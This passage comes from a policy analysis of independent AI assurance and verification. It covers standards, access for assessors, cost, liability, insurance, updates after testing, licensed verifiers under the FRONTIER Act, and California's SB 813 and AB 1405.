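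Since the roadmap appeared, the National Physical Laboratory has announced a Centre for AI Measurement, which could help with the missing standards. The government also committed £11 million to new assurance methods and planned the first round of applications for spring 2026. That money is for risks from highly capable AI, so it may do little to improve tests of housing lists or loan models.

### Restricted access

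Even a skilled assessor can do little if the developer refuses to share information. The UK roadmap attributes refusals to commercial secrecy, pressure to deliver products and ignorance of the risks. Some companies never recorded what an assessor would ask for, such as why they changed a threshold. Others might cooperate but don't know what an assessor needs, and fear that sharing too much would expose their systems to attack.

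Access is harder still to get when the deployer bought the system. A clinic can give an assessor its own records, but the renewal program belongs to a software company, and that company may rent its language model from another. The assessor might need permission from all three, and any of them can refuse.

One technical remedy is a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment in which an assessor can test a model without being able to copy it. The enclave can also hide the test questions from the developer, who then cannot train the model to answer them. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this approach with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. A hospital could use something similar to test a vendor's sepsis model without revealing patients' records to the vendor or seeing the vendor's code. However, an enclave does not make a reluctant developer take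 part.

The UK consortium's map of information needs should help willing developers, who could use it to agree on a list of documents before signing a contract. Partnership on AI expects some developers to open their systems to assessors because customers demand it, but thinks governments may also need to act more directly to secure access. That seems right, since developers with bad systems have the most reason to refuse.

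### Unsettled standards

Two competent assessors can reach different verdicts on the same loan model because they use different measures. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* notes that the general US framework for managing AI risk, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology released in 2023, is voluntary. The international standards body ISO was still in the early planning stage for AI agent standards when Pratt wrote. The tools on the market are no substitute for agreed standards. The UK roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum finding that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

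A standard that works in one country may also miss a major problem in another. Dias's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* describes a common bias benchmark that covers race, religion, disability and several other characteristics but leaves out caste, a major source of discrimination in India. Researchers there had to rewrite the questions, have people check them, translate them into seven languages and devise new measures before they could begin testing.

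Participants at the Glasgow meeting suggested standardising how systems are tested more than the score they must reach. A rule that a loan model must reach a certain accuracy could soon be out of date, or too lenient for a bank whose customers rarely default. A process standard might require the assessor to test the model on applicants who were not in its training data, report errors separately for each group and state how many cases were too incomplete to use. This would leave more to the assessor's judgement, so the need for good assessors would be greater.

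### Cost

Skilled labour is usually the largest expense, as it was when PwC tested Standard Chartered's email tool. Larger tests can also be expensive to run. Dias, who interviewed 20 assurance practitioners in Asia, Africa and Latin America, reports that access to a commercial model can cost thousands of dollars and that an assessment can take several months or more to design and carry out. Many interviewees also had trouble getting enough computing power.

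Extra layers of certification make outside checks more expensive. The UK roadmap gives the example of an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. Approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost. A small assessor that specialises in hospital software could also have to choose between paying and staying out if it had to certify every method it uses.

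Each deployer would pay less for testing if deployers shared a test or if developers paid a levy. Dias suggests a cheaper first step for developing countries, which is to examine how an organisation manages its AI before paying for large-scale technical tests. An assessor can find out in a day that a clinic has no record of its program's errors, but finding out how many there were would take longer.

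### Unclear liability and the role of insurance

If the renewal program harms a patient, she might sue the software company, the clinic or the doctor who was supposed to supervise it. Each may hope that the contract or the court will make one of the others pay, which gives all of them less reason to pay for a test. Testing can also increase a clinic's legal risk, because a clinic that keeps using the program after receiving a report of a dangerous fault is in a worse position in court than one that never tested it.

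Insurers could make outside checks more common by offering lower premiums to clinics whose systems have passed an independent test. But insurers need reliable tests and a history of claims to set those premiums, and neither exists yet for most AI applications. Partnership on AI therefore concludes that insurance is "not a ready-made lever" for increasing assurance, though it expects the two to support each other eventually.

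Insurance will also mainly cover harms that lead to legal claims, so an insurer would examine dangerous prescriptions and discriminatory lending much more closely than loan refusals that are mistaken but lawful.

Some firms are trying to sell standards, audits and insurance together. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, does this for AI agents and has a joint offering with the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants. Accountants have long-established rules on independence and are used to signing reports that strangers rely on. They would still need AI specialists to do the testing, and clients normally choose and pay their own accountants.

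### Systems that change after the test

If a vendor updates the renewal program every month and an assessor tests it once a year, 11 of every 12 versions reach patients without an outside test. Yet deployers request monitoring after launch less than any other service, according to Pratt.

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This avoids a new assessment for every small adjustment, but it gives developers a reason to describe their future changes as broadly as possible.

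A deployer could instead buy a year of assessment upfront. The assessor would run a fixed set of cases after every update and investigate any important answer that changed. She would need to keep some cases secret and replace others regularly so that the developer couldn't tune the program to pass. Rerunning the cases would cost far less than repeating the whole assessment, because finding and grading them is most of the work.

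An assessor who arrives after something has gone wrong also needs to know what happened beforehand. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late unless companies keep records as they go. If a clinic's log shows only "renewed" and the date, nobody can tell which version of the program made the decision or what patient information it had.

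### How a verifier's licence would work

Several US proposals try to address skills, access and standards together by licensing assessors, which they call independent verification organisations. The July 2026 draft of the US House's *FRONTIER Act*, a bill on the most powerful general models, describes such a licence most fully. Representative Lori Trahan, who led the original version with Representative Jay Obernolte, has since revised it, and he has not formally joined the new bill.

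Under the July draft, an organisation applies for a verifier's licence from a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. Its plan describes the tests it will use, how it will keep them up to date, how it will get faults corrected and what qualifications its staff have. The under secretary grants a licence only after finding that the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. Licensed verifiers must also disclose where their money comes from.

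A very large developer must then hire a licensed verifier and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The verifier reports at least every six months and sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, which leaves less room to negotiate the wording. It must list anything that limited its work and report within seven days if it decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The developer publishes a redacted version of each regular report.

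A verifier can lose its licence if it departs from its plan, if its methods become obsolete or if a model it approved turns out to be unsafe. It keeps the licence in the last case if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. The risk of losing a licence gives verifiers a strong reason to look for faults, which Gujarat's auditors lacked under the old system. It may also encourage verifiers to protect themselves by listing dozens of minor worries, and a developer could then miss the serious one.

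The developer still chooses and pays the verifier. The draft's best protection against leniency is the under secretary's power to order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings, much as the engineering colleges repeated pollution readings. But the draft does not require a different verifier to do the repeat assessment.

### Legal protection for those who pass

Fathom wants developers to volunteer for verification, partly in return for "legal clarity". That could mean protection in lawsuits. The original version of California's Senate Bill 813, for example, would have let private organisations certify AI systems and given certified developers a legal presumption in their favour in civil suits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. A patient suing over a bad renewal would then have had to overcome that presumption as well as prove her case.

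Such a presumption would probably attract many developers. It would also make a lenient certificate more valuable to them, because it would protect them from the people most likely to expose the certificate's faults. A safer version would apply only to harms the verifier had tested for, and would lapse when the developer changed the system or withheld information.

Under the verification rules in the July FRONTIER draft, victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection from lawsuits, few firms might accept the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But this much protection means that a merely careless verifier would risk losing its licence without having to pay damages.

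The Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for AI legislation, argues that auditors do careful work because they fear losing their reputation. It cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The example also supports the opposite view, because Andersen had a strong reputation to lose and approved the accounts anyway.

### The case for licensed verifiers and the case against

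Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he calls for a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Fathom accepts no corporate donations, but it is not neutral, since the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists it as the source of California's bill. Fathom's strongest point is that government agencies would struggle to hire enough specialists to test everything themselves.

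Competition improves a product when buyers want quality and can recognise it. But a developer hiring a verifier may want the quickest favourable report, and then competition makes verifiers more lenient. Licensing limits this leniency if the regulator checks verifiers' work and withdraws some licences.

Critics also doubt that the most powerful models need a private market for outside checks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a blueprint for building such a market from scratch, points out that government testing could be faster and more independent because there are only roughly five leading developers. In a joint letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and organisations including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen ask for compulsory independent audits and for binding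 safety standards set by the government, not the companies. A verifier that only checks whether a company follows its own rules can give a good report to a company whose rules are weak.

Private verifiers would be most useful for sector applications, because no agency could test every loan model, clinical program and benefits system in the country. Yet most of the proposals apply only to the few companies that a government could plausibly test itself.

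### Where the laws stand and what they would reach

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency will convene working groups on safety standards and set requirements for verification organisations, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The scheme is voluntary and covers "AI systems and models", which could include a loan model. The office's summary does not mention a legal presumption. The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*. Only registered auditors may offer or conduct AI audits. In November Newsom released a plan for carrying out the laws. Fathom (2026) welcomed the plan, saying it reflected many of Fathom's own recommendations.

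Congress has moved more slowly. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal proposals as they stood on 4 December. Two rely on verification organisations, while the third, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None would override stronger state laws.

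| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it requires | Would it reach a loan model or renewal program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law, in effect from 1 January 2027 | Standards for verifiers, with voluntary assessments | Yes, if the developer volunteers |
| California AB 1405 | Law | Registration of AI auditors | Yes, but only when someone commissions an audit |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law | A study of how to license verifiers | Depends on any later bill |
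| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Yearly audits of the largest models' developers | No |
| New York A. 11636 | Introduced in July 2026 | Yearly verification of large frontier developers | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill before Congress | Assessment by licensed verifiers, with no binding federal safety standards | No |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced | Government approval before an advanced model's release | No |
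| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Testing by government evaluators against government standards | No |

The July FRONTIER draft would affect few companies. It would require a developer to hire a licensed verifier only if, over three years, the developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. The company that sells the renewal program would be far below both figures. If it rents its language model from a developer that exceeds them, the verifier would examine that model for catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons, but would have no reason to test whether it reads kidney results correctly.

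Some provisions in the frontier AI bills would also work well for AI used in particular sectors. New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026) would require the verifier to publish its own summary, so the developer could not choose the wording. The verifier would also check whether the company's public statements matched the findings. From 2029, only accredited verifiers could do the work, and the state could bar their staff from taking jobs with developers for a time afterwards. A hospital could already write the requirements for a published summary and a check of public statements into a contract.

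California's voluntary scheme is therefore the most likely of these measures to bring an outside assessor to a clinic or bank. Without a legal presumption, a developer's main reason to volunteer is that customers want to see the result. The state is a large customer and recently began requiring AI vendors that seek its contracts to address bias and civil rights violations. If it also asked them for a report from a verification organisation, vendors of benefits software would have a reason to volunteer, and smaller cities that buy the same software could ask for a copy.
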